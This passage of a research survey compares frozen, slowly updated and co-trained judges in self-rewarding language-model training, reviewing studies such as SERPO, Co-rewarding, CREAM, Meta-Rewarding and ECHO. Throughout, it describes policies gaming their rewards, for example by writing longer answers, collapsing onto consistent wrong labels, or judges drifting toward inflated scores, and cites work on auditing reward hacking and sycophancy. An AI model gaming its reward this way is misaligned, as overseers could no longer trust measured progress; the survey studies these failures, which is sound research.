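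The moving labels did not always fail. On the easiest third of DAPO, training showed no collapse over three passes, even when the researchers picked the easy problems by how often the base model's answers agreed with each other, without using correct answers. On the 12,000 training problems of the MATH dataset, the collapse appeared only after more than two passes. The researchers' explanation is that on hard problems, it is easier for a model to become consistent than to become right. They also found that correct answers for 1% of DAPO were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak.

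### Frozen and moving judges compared directly

*Prism* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, because its judge does read the policy's answers. The main model, SenseNova-U1, produces illustrated sequences, such as a recipe with a picture for each step. A copy of the model judges the text and the pictures separately, passing or failing each. If only one passes, a copy revises the other to match, and the policy trains on the corrected sequence. If both pass, the policy is trained to recover the text from the pictures. If both fail, training makes the policy less likely to produce that text.

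The researchers ran this once with frozen copies as the judge and once with a judge that they updated jointly with the policy. With the frozen judge, the share of sequences in which both parts passed rose from 49.3% to 59.3% over 38 updates. With the jointly updated judge, it rose from 50.6% to 87.4% by the middle of the run, so a developer watching only the pass rate would have preferred that run. When that run ended after 34 updates, 70.59% of its outputs contained no picture, compared with 0.00% for the frozen judge. In the last two updates, even the jointly updated judge was failing more than half of the picture sequences.

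This is the strongest direct evidence for freezing, because the difference is very large and a missing picture is easy to verify. But it comes from one run of each kind, each a single pass through about 2,400 prompts. The cause is also less certain than the comparison suggests. *Prism* describes frozen copies doing the judging, rewriting and verification, and attributes the collapse to updating them jointly. If the rewriter was updated too, the policy was training partly on corrections from a deteriorating model, which could have ruined the pictures even if the judge's verdicts were sound.

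The frozen judge did not need to be especially accurate. It agreed with human annotators on 79.8% of 400 verdicts, and the annotators found flaws in 14.4% of the text and picture sequences it passed.

*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) found much less difference. Its judge describes what an answer lacks, and the rating is the similarity between numerical representations of the answer and the critique. Stranges and Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on fresh answers, using either the initial model or the current one as the judge. They expected the fixed judge to be more stable, because a moving one changes the targets during training. The model trained with the fixed judge won 52.0% of comparisons against the original model, and the one trained with the moving judge won 51.3%. The difference was not statistically significant.

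This null result is weak evidence against freezing, because neither policy learned much. A random judge produced a win rate of 49.9%, and even with the fixed judge the DPO loss fell by only 0.0059, from a starting value of about 0.69. The current policy had barely changed, so it was nearly the same judge as the frozen one.

It is also unclear what a moving judge drifts towards. One worry is that it comes to prefer whatever the policy writes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested a version of this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models from base model through fine-tuning and DPO. Training made the models' short stories more predictable. But when the same models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one did not grow by even one percentage point. They became more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

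Training a model to write therefore changes how it judges, though not necessarily in favour of its own style. These models went through ordinary post-training, which did not use their own verdicts, so a self-rewarding loop might pull the judge more strongly toward its own style. Even without that, a judge that increasingly favoured length would be a problem in such a loop, because the policy can easily write longer answers.

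### Frozen weights, changing criteria

SERPO is the most developed case for a frozen judge. Wang and colleagues train only the policy, while a frozen writer keeps revising the grading criteria.

The policy writes eight answers to each question. The judge checks one answer against one criterion at a time, writes out its reasoning and ends with "true" or "false". SERPO uses the probability of "true" relative to "false" as the score, rather than the verdict itself, so that borderline answers don't all receive the same score. It reverses the score for criteria that describe a mistake.

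The method then stores a good, a normal and a bad answer. With s for an answer's overall score, it picks the three that maximise

(s_good − s_normal)(s_normal − s_bad)(s_good − s_bad).

The rule gives 0.128 for scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 but 0.056 for 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so it favours three clearly separated levels of quality. On every third visit to a question, the frozen writer receives up to nine stored answers and generates new criteria that might explain the differences between them.

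SERPO measures the usefulness of each criterion as d = v·a. Here v is four times the variance of the criterion's scores over the stored answers. The other factor, a, is the share of good–normal, good–bad and normal–bad pairs that the scores put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order, or zero if that difference is negative. If three good answers score 0.9 on a criterion, three normal ones score 0.5 and three bad ones score 0.1, then v is about 0.43, a is 1 and d is about 0.43. A criterion that every answer satisfies has d = 0. SERPO deletes criteria that stay among the least useful for three rounds in a row, and weights the rest by d when it computes the reward.

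One question comes from a woman in her third trimester with persistent headaches. The initial criteria were broad, covering topics such as assessment by a clinician and warning signs. Once both good and normal answers recommended contacting a clinician, that advice no longer separated them, so the writer narrowed the criterion to same-day assessment. A later revision split off criteria for checking blood pressure and urine protein, which help detect pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

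Wang and colleagues tested variants on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to find out which parts mattered. The policy trained on 500 questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical advice, without seeing reference answers or official criteria. GPT-5.1 then graded the policy's new answers to the same questions. The policy did not train on MedQA or LLMEval-Med, which are also medical tests.

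| Variant | HealthBench | MedQA | LLMEval-Med | Answer length, relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.30 | 53.81 | 59.82 | 1.00 |
| Full SERPO | 49.83 | 54.73 | 62.50 | 1.38 |
| Judge also trained | 43.22 | 53.65 | 62.21 | 1.76 |
| Criteria writer also trained | 43.82 | 53.80 | 62.96 | 1.94 |
| Criteria never updated | 43.54 | 53.47 | 63.56 | 2.29 |

Training the judge lowered the HealthBench score by 6.6 points, and training the writer lowered it by 6.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed evaluators provide a stable reference for scoring. But keeping the criteria fixed also lowered the score, by 6.3 points, so the results favour freezing the evaluators' weights while letting the criteria change. The answers also grew longest when the criteria never changed, which may mean that the policy was covering a fixed checklist by writing more.

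The case against training the judge is weaker than the HealthBench column suggests. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they trained the judge, so the lower score may be due to a poor training signal rather than to the judge changing during training. On LLMEval-Med, the full method scored lower than two of the variants. The three seeds behind each score vary only the evaluation, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

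Two baselines in the same study show that frozen weights guarantee little on their own. Both used a frozen copy of the model to process the answers, but based the reward on agreement among the policy's current answers. Rewarding the most common main recommendation raised the HealthBench score only to 34.27, and in a longer plot the score drifted back towards the untrained model's. Rewarding answers for covering widely shared claims worked better, reaching 43.71. As the answers became more alike, agreement distinguished them less.

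*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* found an even larger benefit from changing the criteria. In its main method, a frozen copy of the initial model takes two candidate answers, writes tests for evidence that would favour one over the other, and checks the input for that evidence. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects a user's stated preferences, writing new tests for the policy's latest answers gave a score of 77.77. Keeping the original tests gave 46.57, barely above the untrained model's 44.72. On MOSEI, a sentiment task with a fixed set of labels, the gap was much smaller, with 71.73 for new tests and 69.40 for the original ones. This may be because old tests fail when the policy starts to produce answers they were not written for. Each version was trained only once, and the judge stayed frozen in all of them.

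Changing the criteria loses some of the comparability that makes a frozen judge attractive. SERPO also rescales each criterion so that the average stored bad answer scores 0 and the average good one scores 1, provided the two averages are far enough apart. A reward of 0.6 late in training therefore doesn't mean what it meant at the start. The policy can still learn because its updates use only differences in reward between answers to the same question at the same step. To measure progress, a developer has to rescore old and new answers against one fixed list of criteria.

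### One set of weights for two jobs

*SPARK* (2025) trains a single model to solve problems and to evaluate solutions, rather than freezing the judge. It reuses answers from reinforcement learning as examples for evaluation. This is meant to make the two abilities reinforce each other. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tried this design on programming in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* and found no lasting benefit.

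The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and trained only an adapter, a set of added weights that made up about 1% of the total. In the baseline, the model wrote programs for 311 short Python problems and was rewarded according to the share of unit tests they passed. The second version added a training phase after each reinforcement learning phase. This phase updated the same adapter and used the same programs to teach the model to repair failing code and choose the better of two solutions.

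After five iterations, the version with the extra phase had drifted about 34 times as far from the original model as the baseline had, despite a stronger penalty on drift. Its KL divergence from the original, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's outputs have moved, was 0.0822, compared with 0.0024 for the baseline. Its success rate on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, was 0.7707, while the baseline scored 0.7963, the same as the untrained model. The average length of the programs used to train it fell from 185 tokens to 95, while the baseline's stayed near 180.

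The drift is clear, but the HumanEval gap is about four problems. Batjargal and Tomuro used only one random seed and do not claim the gap is statistically significant. The version with the extra phase also trained for more steps, and they did not run a baseline with the same number of steps, so some of the drift may come from the additional training.

More importantly for the choice of judge, the rewards in both versions came from running the programs, so the model's verdicts could not distort the reward even if it became a worse judge. The study also did not test a frozen judge. The label "judging" describes only a small part of the extra training, because repair examples had a weight of 1.0 and comparisons between solutions had a weight of 0.05. Batjargal and Tomuro mainly found that learning to repair code interfered with learning to write it.

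They prefer to use a separate adapter for the evaluation tasks. That would prevent the interference and still let the judge learn, so the argument about two jobs more directly supports separating the weights than freezing them.

### Whether a frozen judge limits progress

Critics object that a frozen judge must eventually hold the policy back. As the policy improves, it rarely gives obviously bad answers, and the judge has to choose between fairly good ones. *J-Zero* (2026) updates its judge to suit the latest policy for this reason. It reports that the judge's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 92.61 to 93.95 during training, so a judge can adapt to the policy without getting worse.

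The runs with fixed standards have not reached such a limit yet. SERPO's score on HealthBench rose by a further 3.6% when Wang and colleagues extended training from 30 to 45 epochs (passes through the questions). In another run, they trained for 30 epochs on HealthBench and then 30 on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. During the second half, the ResearchQA score rose from 63.99 to 75.80, and the HealthBench score still rose from 48.51 to 51.35. The judge's weights stayed fixed in both runs, although the criteria changed.

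A policy can still improve more when it is judged by a better standard. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with a frozen 27-billion-parameter model that used HealthBench's official criteria, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached 56.14. SERPO had achieved about three quarters of that improvement. The remaining gap shows roughly how much the weaker standard limited the policy on these questions, but it is not evidence that updating the self-judge would have closed the gap, since training the judge widened it in the ablation.

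In *Prism*, replacing the frozen self-judge with a somewhat more accurate outside judge, Qwen3.7 Plus, made little difference overall. Qwen3.7 Plus agreed with human annotators on 82.5% of verdicts, but the policy trained with it scored 88.9 on GenEval, a test of image generation, compared with 89.2 under the frozen self-judge. That policy did slightly better on two of the eight benchmarks, tied on one and did worse on five. The judge's accuracy probably did not limit the policy's performance over such a short run.

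The stored majority votes of Shafayat and colleagues have a more definite limit. A policy that matched every label would reproduce the base model's majority answers on the training problems, including the wrong ones. Those answers are still right more often than the model's single attempts, which left enough room for training on them to match what the moving labels achieved. Training on correct answers went further. On DAPO, performance with the moving labels peaked at only about 75% of the final performance with correct answers.

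All of these runs are short for a claim about long-term limits. Training in *Prism* lasted 38 updates, and Shafayat and colleagues' model, trained on moving labels, had collapsed by 1,200 steps. SERPO's 45 epochs on HealthBench come to about 470 batches of 48 questions. To show that a frozen judge imposes a ceiling, a run with a frozen judge would have to level off while an otherwise identical run with a moving judge kept improving. In *Prism* and on DAPO, the run with the moving judge broke down too early for that comparison.

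## The case for updating the judge slowly

A frozen judge does not improve as the policy improves. Advocates of a slowly updated judge want it to benefit from the policy's progress without letting the policy set its own rewards, so they make the judge follow the policy with a lag. A change in the policy then has no immediate effect on the rewards, but lasting improvements are eventually incorporated into the judge. Moving-average target networks in reinforcement learning use the same kind of lag.

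### How a lag protects the labels

In Co-rewarding-II, the moving-average method of Zhang and colleagues, the teacher and the policy each write eight answers to a question. The teacher's majority answer becomes the label, and each of the policy's answers earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the average of the policy's eight rewards from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

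One failure in the same study shows why the source of the label matters. A policy that had trained on its own majority votes worked correctly through a continued fraction, reached 142, and then gave 0 as its final answer. Suppose five of its eight answers end in 0 and three in 142. If the policy's own votes set the label, the label is 0. The five wrong answers then get +0.77 each and the three right ones −1.29, so training increases the majority for 0. If the label comes from an older model that still answers 142, the wrong answers get −0.77 each and the right ones +1.29, so training makes the error less likely.

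The teacher's weights φ follow the policy's weights θ by a moving average whose rate changes over the K steps of the run:

φₖ = ρₖφₖ₋₁ + (1 − ρₖ)θₖ

ρₖ = 1 − ½(ρ_end − ρ_start)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Zhang and colleagues set ρ_start to 0.99 and ρ_end to 0.9999. As printed, the formula runs from 0.9901 to exactly 1, but this makes little difference over a few hundred steps. Over 300 steps, the original model's share of the teacher falls to about 30% by the midpoint and only to about 23% by the end.

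The teacher has to generate its eight answers every time a question comes up in training, whereas a developer with a frozen teacher could compute all the labels once.

### Three speeds compared

Zhang and colleagues also ran the method with a teacher that never updates, and ordinary majority voting, in which the current policy supplies the labels. Together these runs are the closest available to a direct test of the three speeds. They trained on DAPO-14k, the 14,109 English problems in DAPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four mathematics tests and includes training on the correct answers for comparison. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, GSM8K has 1,319 grade-school problems, and AMC and AIME24 come from American mathematics contests.

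| Model | Source of the labels | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Moving-average teacher | 80.6 | 94.01 | 54.37 | 16.35 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fixed teacher | 78.0 | 88.40 | 51.66 | 15.94 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Current policy | 78.6 | 91.66 | 50.00 | 11.25 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct answers | 86.6 | 87.19 | 61.75 | 24.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Moving-average teacher | 49.8 | 78.62 | 19.73 | 8.02 |
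| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Fixed teacher | 45.0 | 76.72 | 17.92 | 8.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Current policy | 42.8 | 70.96 | 17.62 | 8.74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Correct answers | 49.4 | 78.17 | 25.90 | 9.17 |

The moving average beat the fixed teacher on every test except AIME24 with Llama, where they tied. Averaged over the four tests, its lead was 2.8 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset instead, the lead shrank to 1.8 and 1.3 points, but the moving average still led on every test. The comparison between fixed and current-policy labels is less clear. With Qwen on DAPO-14k, the fixed teacher did better than the current policy on AMC and AIME24 and worse on the other two tests.

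The GSM8K scores for Qwen deserve some suspicion. Before training, the model scores 27.82 on GSM8K but 72.4 on the much harder MATH500, so on GSM8K it probably often finds the right answer but fails to present it in the required form. A model can learn the form without an answer key, which may be why a method without one could beat training on the correct answers.

Label accuracy is more informative than the final scores. The moving-average teacher's labels became steadily more accurate during training. The fixed teacher's accuracy barely changed, staying around 25% for Qwen3-4B-Base, while the current policy's improved briefly and then fell almost to zero. Advocates of a slow judge would predict this pattern, which shows that the moving-average teacher itself improved.

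Another method in the study, Co-rewarding-I, helps show that the lag matters. It labels each question with the current policy's majority answer to a paraphrase, and labels the paraphrase with the majority answer to the original. The policy therefore has to give the same answer to both versions, but there is no delay. Training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, whereas the lagging teacher was stable on both. Adding paraphrases to the lagging teacher left Qwen3-8B-Base's average on the four tests unchanged at 61.3.

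### What the comparison leaves open

The scores for current-policy labels overstate how well that method works, because at least some of them come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the main results match those that an appendix lists as pre-collapse. After the collapse, the model's score fell from 73.4 to 2.8 on MATH500 and from 64.06 to 4.85 on GSM8K. Its score on CRUX, a test of predicting what short programs do, barely fell, from 53.00 to 52.75, probably because the model had learned to attach a wrong final answer to reasoning that was still mostly sound.

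The larger Qwen model and the Llama model collapsed too, so their rows in the table presumably also show earlier checkpoints. The moving average's advantage would be far larger than a few points for a developer who lets training run to the end, and closer to the table's figures for one who knows when to stop. But knowing when to stop usually requires some problems with known answers, and Zhang and colleagues tracked their runs on 5,000 such test problems. They do not specify whether the moving-average and fixed-teacher rows come from the best checkpoint or the last.

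They also give only one score per setting, with no spread across repeated training runs, which matters most for the small tests. AMC has only 83 problems, so the 2.7-point lead over the fixed teacher is about two problems. The result is consistent across models and training sets, which is better evidence than any single gap.

The teacher is also the reference policy, so a penalty discourages the policy from moving away from the original model in the frozen run, and from a more recent model in the moving-average run. Part of the moving-average run's lead could come from this extra freedom to move. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so the effect is probably small, and the rising accuracy of the labels is a simpler explanation.

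The biggest gap in applying this to self-rewarding training in general is that this teacher answers questions and does not rank preferences. A judge that reads the policy's answers can misjudge one that no earlier model would have produced, and updating the judge slowly doesn't help with that. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare for equality, so it can't work the same way for essays.

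### How slow the average should be

Zhang and colleagues tried one schedule, so their results say little about the best speed. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did vary the speed, in a setting that borrows the target network by name. They train a classifier, the auditor, to detect answers that exploit a reward model, while a policy learns to evade it. The policy trains against a delayed copy of the auditor. With ξ for the auditor's weights and ξ* for the copy's, the update is

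ξ* ← ρξ* + (1 − ρ)ξ, with ρ = 0.995.

The delay is meant to keep the policy from overfitting to the auditor's latest state, which could cause the two to cycle. Beigi and colleagues repeated the experiment with ρ at 0.990 and 0.999. The final policy's share of sycophantic answers was 38.1% at 0.990, 36.4% at the default of 0.995 and 36.7% at 0.999, so an average five times slower than the default worked about as well. But every run used some averaging, so the experiment can't show that the policy needed a delayed copy. The auditor is also trained on its own examples and its weights don't follow the policy's, which makes it a separately trained judge with a smoothed output.

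### Remembering verdicts instead of weights

A judge can also keep a record of its earlier decisions. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a judge that does rank preferences. It trains the judge on pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a public set of human-labelled comparisons, but takes the rewards from the judge's own verdicts.

At each visit to a pair, the judge writes eight critiques comparing the two answers, each ending with a verdict of −1 for the first answer or +1 for the second. Let v be the average of the eight verdicts, and m the average of all the labels the pair has received so far, beginning with the untrained model's. The new label is the sign of v + m. If v is −0.25 and m is 0.5, the label is +1, even though the current judge slightly favors the first answer. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward of +1 and the others −1. If v + m is zero, the judge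 receives no reward. Critiques that resemble the majority earn a small bonus if their verdict matches the label.

The record is hard to overturn. If it holds a single +1, even eight votes for −1 only bring the sum to zero, so a pair needs at least two visits with strong opposition before its label changes sign.

Liang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and tested the resulting judges on five preference-judging benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, the full method averaged 73.5. Removing the record of past labels lowered the average to 70.4, slightly below the untrained model's 70.9. Removing the current votes lowered it to 72.3.

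That last variant is effectively a frozen judge, because without the current votes, the average of past labels never moves from the untrained model's verdict. ConsistRM therefore also compares all three kinds of judge, and they rank in the same order as in Co-rewarding. A mixture of old and new does best, followed by the frozen labels and then the current votes alone. The differences are too small to rely on heavily. Plain majority voting, which has neither the record nor the bonus for typical critiques, reached 71.7, which is 1.3 points above the version that lacked only the record.

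The labels also became more accurate, rising from 80.25% to 91.50% agreement with the human labels over 320 steps. But the judge's task was easier than it would be in a self-rewarding loop, for two reasons. The answer pairs never changed, so no policy was searching for the judge's mistakes. Liang and colleagues also used human labels, though only to select the data, dropping every pair on which the model already agreed with the human label in all eight attempts.

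### Checking one judge against the last

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) use the current policy to produce the labels and the previous round's model to estimate how reliable those labels are. They focus on models of around 7 billion parameters, whose gains from self-rewarding can fade after a few rounds. They hypothesize that reward errors accumulate across rounds, partly because self-rewarding forces the model to pick a winner between answers of nearly equal quality.

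Models of this size often can't follow a long judging prompt, so CREAM scores an answer by log π(y|x) − log πref(y|x), the same quantity that appears in the DPO loss. This makes the feedback loop unusually tight, because the answer the policy already favours relative to the reference becomes y⁺, and DPO then makes the policy favour it more. Wang and colleagues prove that alternating between labelling and training in this way converges, but the loss would also converge if training kept reinforcing the model's mistakes.

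To weaken the loop, CREAM has the previous round's model rank the same answers. The agreement between the two rankings gives a consistency rate C, and the loss becomes

C · L(y⁺, y⁻) + (1 − C) · L(y⁻, y⁺),

where L(a, b) is the DPO loss when a is the preferred answer. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty that pulls the policy's preference towards 50–50.

The derivative of the new loss with respect to the margin u, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, is σ(u) − C. In ordinary DPO, C is 1, so the derivative is always negative and training keeps widening the margin. At C = 0.8, training stops widening it once σ(u) reaches 0.8, at a margin of about 1.39. At C = 0.5, where the two rankings agree no more than they would by chance, training pulls the margin back to zero.

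Wang and colleagues report that CREAM improved both the consistency of the rewards and the model's performance. CREAM should work best against noise, meaning verdicts that flip from one round to the next, and less well against judge drift. Two successive models are only one round of training apart and share most of their errors, so their rankings would still agree while a preference for longer answers gradually built up. Comparing the current ranking with the first model's would catch more of that drift, but would also penalise more of the judge's real improvements.

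### Old answers under a current judge

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* applies the memory to the answers. Wang and colleagues designed the method to stop the best and worst answers from becoming more alike as the policy improves. This convergence caused the ninefold fall in the score gap. Each round has four steps.

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. Its own best answer becomes y⁺ and the worst of the fourteen becomes y⁻.
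2. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model.
3. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the existing y⁺, it takes its place. The rejected answer stays the same.
4. DPO on the revised pairs, starting again from the current model, produces the model for the next round.

Each round of their method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of standard self-rewarding. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 29.44% of comparisons when trained with their method and 19.69% when trained with standard self-rewarding. Nearly all of the gain came from the old rejected answers, since four rounds with those answers and no future model gave 29.06%. The future model contributed a little more after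 a correction for answer length, which put the win rates at 27.94% for the full method, 25.73% without the future model and 19.92% for standard self-rewarding.

The judge here is the current policy, so the method addresses stagnation but not judge drift. The temporal method still beat the standard loop when AutoJ, a separate judging model that stays fixed during training, scored the answers. The benefit therefore evidently comes from the contrast between the answers. Wang and colleagues have since extended the approach to online reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and report benefits there too.

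The gains were smaller on tests with answer keys. Accuracy on GSM8K was 56.3% with the temporal method, compared with 55.0% for standard self-rewarding and 53.0% before either method was applied. Taking the rejected answer y⁻ from the initial model also has a risk. If the chosen answers mostly come from newer models, training can reward any difference between the newer and initial models, even one that doesn't make answers better. For example, once the policy writes longer answers, most pairs will favour length. The average answer on AlpacaEval 2.0 grew by 56% over two rounds of the temporal method, and by 42% over four rounds of the standard one.

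### Errors that arrive late

Critics of slow updating object that the judge will still inherit the policy's errors eventually. If the policy adopts an error and keeps it, the average will come to consist mostly of models that make it, which takes about 69 updates at ρ = 0.99. In the two-state example from reinforcement learning, a moving average likewise slowed the divergence without stopping it.

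The best reply is that a lagging teacher does more than delay the problem. While the teacher still gives the old answer, each training step pushes the policy away from the new one, as in the case of 142 and 0. An error that the policy picks up by chance should therefore disappear before it can take over the average.

This reply doesn't address errors the teacher already makes. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the teacher gives the right one 60% of the time. With eight votes and ties broken at random, the label is right about 71% of the time. The policy can then learn to be right more often than the teacher, and later updates pass the improvement on to the teacher. If the teacher is right only 40% of the time, the label is right about 29% of the time, and the same process reinforces the error. A slow teacher can therefore get better on some questions and worse on others during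 the same run. In the Co-rewarding experiments, the gains evidently outweighed the losses, even for Qwen3-4B-Base, where about three quarters of the fixed teacher's labels were wrong.

However, the cosine schedule makes those experiments a weak test of late errors. In the second half of a 300-step run, the policy replaces only about a quarter of the teacher's weights, so an error that appears then is unlikely to take over. At a constant ρ of 0.99, the original model's share would fall to 5% by step 300, compared with 23% under the schedule. Some of Co-rewarding's stability may therefore come from a teacher that is close to frozen for much of the run. Testing this would require holding ρ constant and training well past the point where current-policy labels collapse.

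## The case for changing the judge along with the policy

A judge that follows the policy slowly is also slow to benefit from the policy's progress. Advocates of co-training want to update the judge every round instead, and give two reasons to think a fixed judge holds the policy back.

The first argument is that a fixed judge limits how much the policy can improve. Yuan and colleagues object to the usual practice of fitting a reward model to human preferences and then freezing it, because the original data then limits how good the reward model can be. They expect a model that both answers and judges to become a better judge as it gets better at following instructions, since grading an answer against a list of criteria is itself an instruction-following task.

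The second reason is that the policy's answers and mistakes change during training, so a fixed judge can become less useful even if it stays just as accurate on the early answers. For example, the policy may ignore half of the question early in training, and later cover everything but get one step wrong. A judge that is good only at noticing missing parts can't tell which of the later answers are better.

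These arguments lead to different predictions. If a fixed judge limits how good the policy can get, a more accurate judge should produce a better policy. If a fixed judge goes stale as the policy changes, a judge trained on the policy's latest answers should outperform one trained the same amount on older answers. Most of the experiments test only the first prediction, including some designed to demonstrate staleness.

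### Three successive models

Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. They also tested how well each model judged human-written answers that people had ranked. The first column below is for a model they fine-tuned on the instruction set alone, without the judging examples.

| | No judging examples | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
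| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Answer pairs ordered as people ordered them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Answers with a perfect grade that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The judge improved a little while the model trained on its own rewards, even though neither round of DPO added judging examples. The two self-rewarding rounds raised the agreement on pairs by 3.0 points, compared with 13.6 points from the judging examples filtered with human rankings. On the last measure, M3 was slightly worse than M2.

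The policy's gains are harder to interpret. M3's answers were 2.3 times as long as M1's, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the higher win rate. When three of the researchers blindly compared answers to 50 prompts, each successive model had a larger advantage over the model in the first column. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.27% to 57.70% between M1 and M3, so the improvement did not extend to mathematics.

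The study has no run in which M1 judges both rounds. M3 may therefore beat M2 simply because it had a second round of training, which a frozen M1 could also have judged. Yuan and colleagues showed that a changing judge can keep working for two rounds, but they did not test whether the change helped.

### Training the judge on its own judgements

In the standard loop, any improvement in judging is a by-product of training on answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* argues that progress will therefore stall quickly, or that the policy will start to exploit the judge. Its remedy is to also train the model on comparisons between its own judgements.

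The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. To keep answers from getting longer, the method picks the shortest answer with a score close to the best as y⁺ and the longest answer with a score close to the worst as y⁻. For comparison, the researchers also ran a standard self-rewarding loop with the same kind of length control. The win rates below are length-corrected and measured against GPT-4 Turbo. Agreement is the share of answer pairs that the judge ranked in the same order as people did.

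| Round | Win rate, standard loop | Win rate, Meta-Rewarding | Human agreement, standard loop | Human agreement, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% | 63.20% | 63.20% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 63.04% | 57.73% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 64.14% | 66.64% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 60.23% | 63.35% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 61.48% | 62.96% |

The judge's agreement with humans fell after round 2 under both methods, by 3.3 points for Meta-Rewarding and 3.9 for the standard loop. Meta-Rewarding also stopped training its judge after round 2, using only pairs of answers in rounds 3 and 4. That may not have caused the drop, because the standard loop never trained its judge on judgements and its agreement fell slightly more. Continued training on answers may have damaged judging in both cases.

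After four rounds, the Meta-Rewarding judge had lost all it gained from judge training and agreed with people about as often as it had at the start, although it was still 1.5 points ahead of the judge in the standard loop. These differences are not very reliable, because the test set has 580 answers to 190 prompts, or roughly 600 pairs, which gives each figure a sampling error of about two points.

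The policy's win rate kept rising even as its judge lost agreement with people, and Meta-Rewarding's largest lead came in round 4. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* suggests that the judge had adapted to answers written by models and so did worse on answers written by people. A second test partly supports this. Each judge chose the best and worst of seven answers from the original Llama model, and GPT-4 compared the two. GPT-4's agreement with the Meta-Rewarding judge rose from 60.06% after round 1 to 64.50% after round 4. But this rise could also mean that the judge had moved towards GPT-4's preferences and away from people's. Telling which explanation is right would require human rankings of model-written answers, which the study did not collect.

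The researchers stopped judge training after two rounds because the comparisons between judgements had become biased toward higher scores. When two judgements gave the same answer different scores, the model at first preferred the higher-scoring judgement 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 97.7% of the time. Further judge training would mostly have taught the model to give higher scores. The same weights also compare the judgements, so this extra check did not prevent the loop from drifting.

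### Critics that learn which advice works

Studies from 2026 mostly change one part of the evaluation and hold another part fixed. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, trained a critic that gives advice, while the task environment supplies the scores. In their method, ECHO, the policy attempts a task and the environment scores the attempt. The critic then writes eight pieces of advice, and the policy makes a new attempt with each. The new scores train both models, and advice earns the critic a reward of

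ln( (1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁) ),

where s₀ is the score before the advice and s₁ the score after it, both between 0 and 1. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 is worth 0.29 and one from 0.10 to 0.15 only 0.05, so the critic has a reason to keep looking for small flaws in good attempts.

Li and colleagues tested ECHO on simulated online shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require repeated searches (DeepSearch). They also ran it with a frozen critic and compared both versions with plain GRPO, which has no critic.

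| Environment | Qwen3-4B: no critic | Frozen critic | Trained critic | Qwen2.5-7B: no critic | Frozen critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
| SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
| DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

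Freezing the critic lowered the score in every case, by an average of 8.3 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger one. On SciWorld, a frozen critic was much worse than no critic. On WebShop, the frozen version looked strong early in training, then slowed down and fell behind.

Li and colleagues attribute this to staleness. They found that the policy's failures changed during training, and that the trained critic's advice changed too. On WebShop, the share of critiques that pointed to a precise error rose from 13% early in training to 42% late. But the frozen critic was presumably the untrained base model, and a critic that never learned the task would fall behind one that did, even if the policy's mistakes stayed the same. The late slowdown on WebShop fits both explanations, because the two critics start out identical. A fairer test of staleness would freeze a critic partway through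 training.

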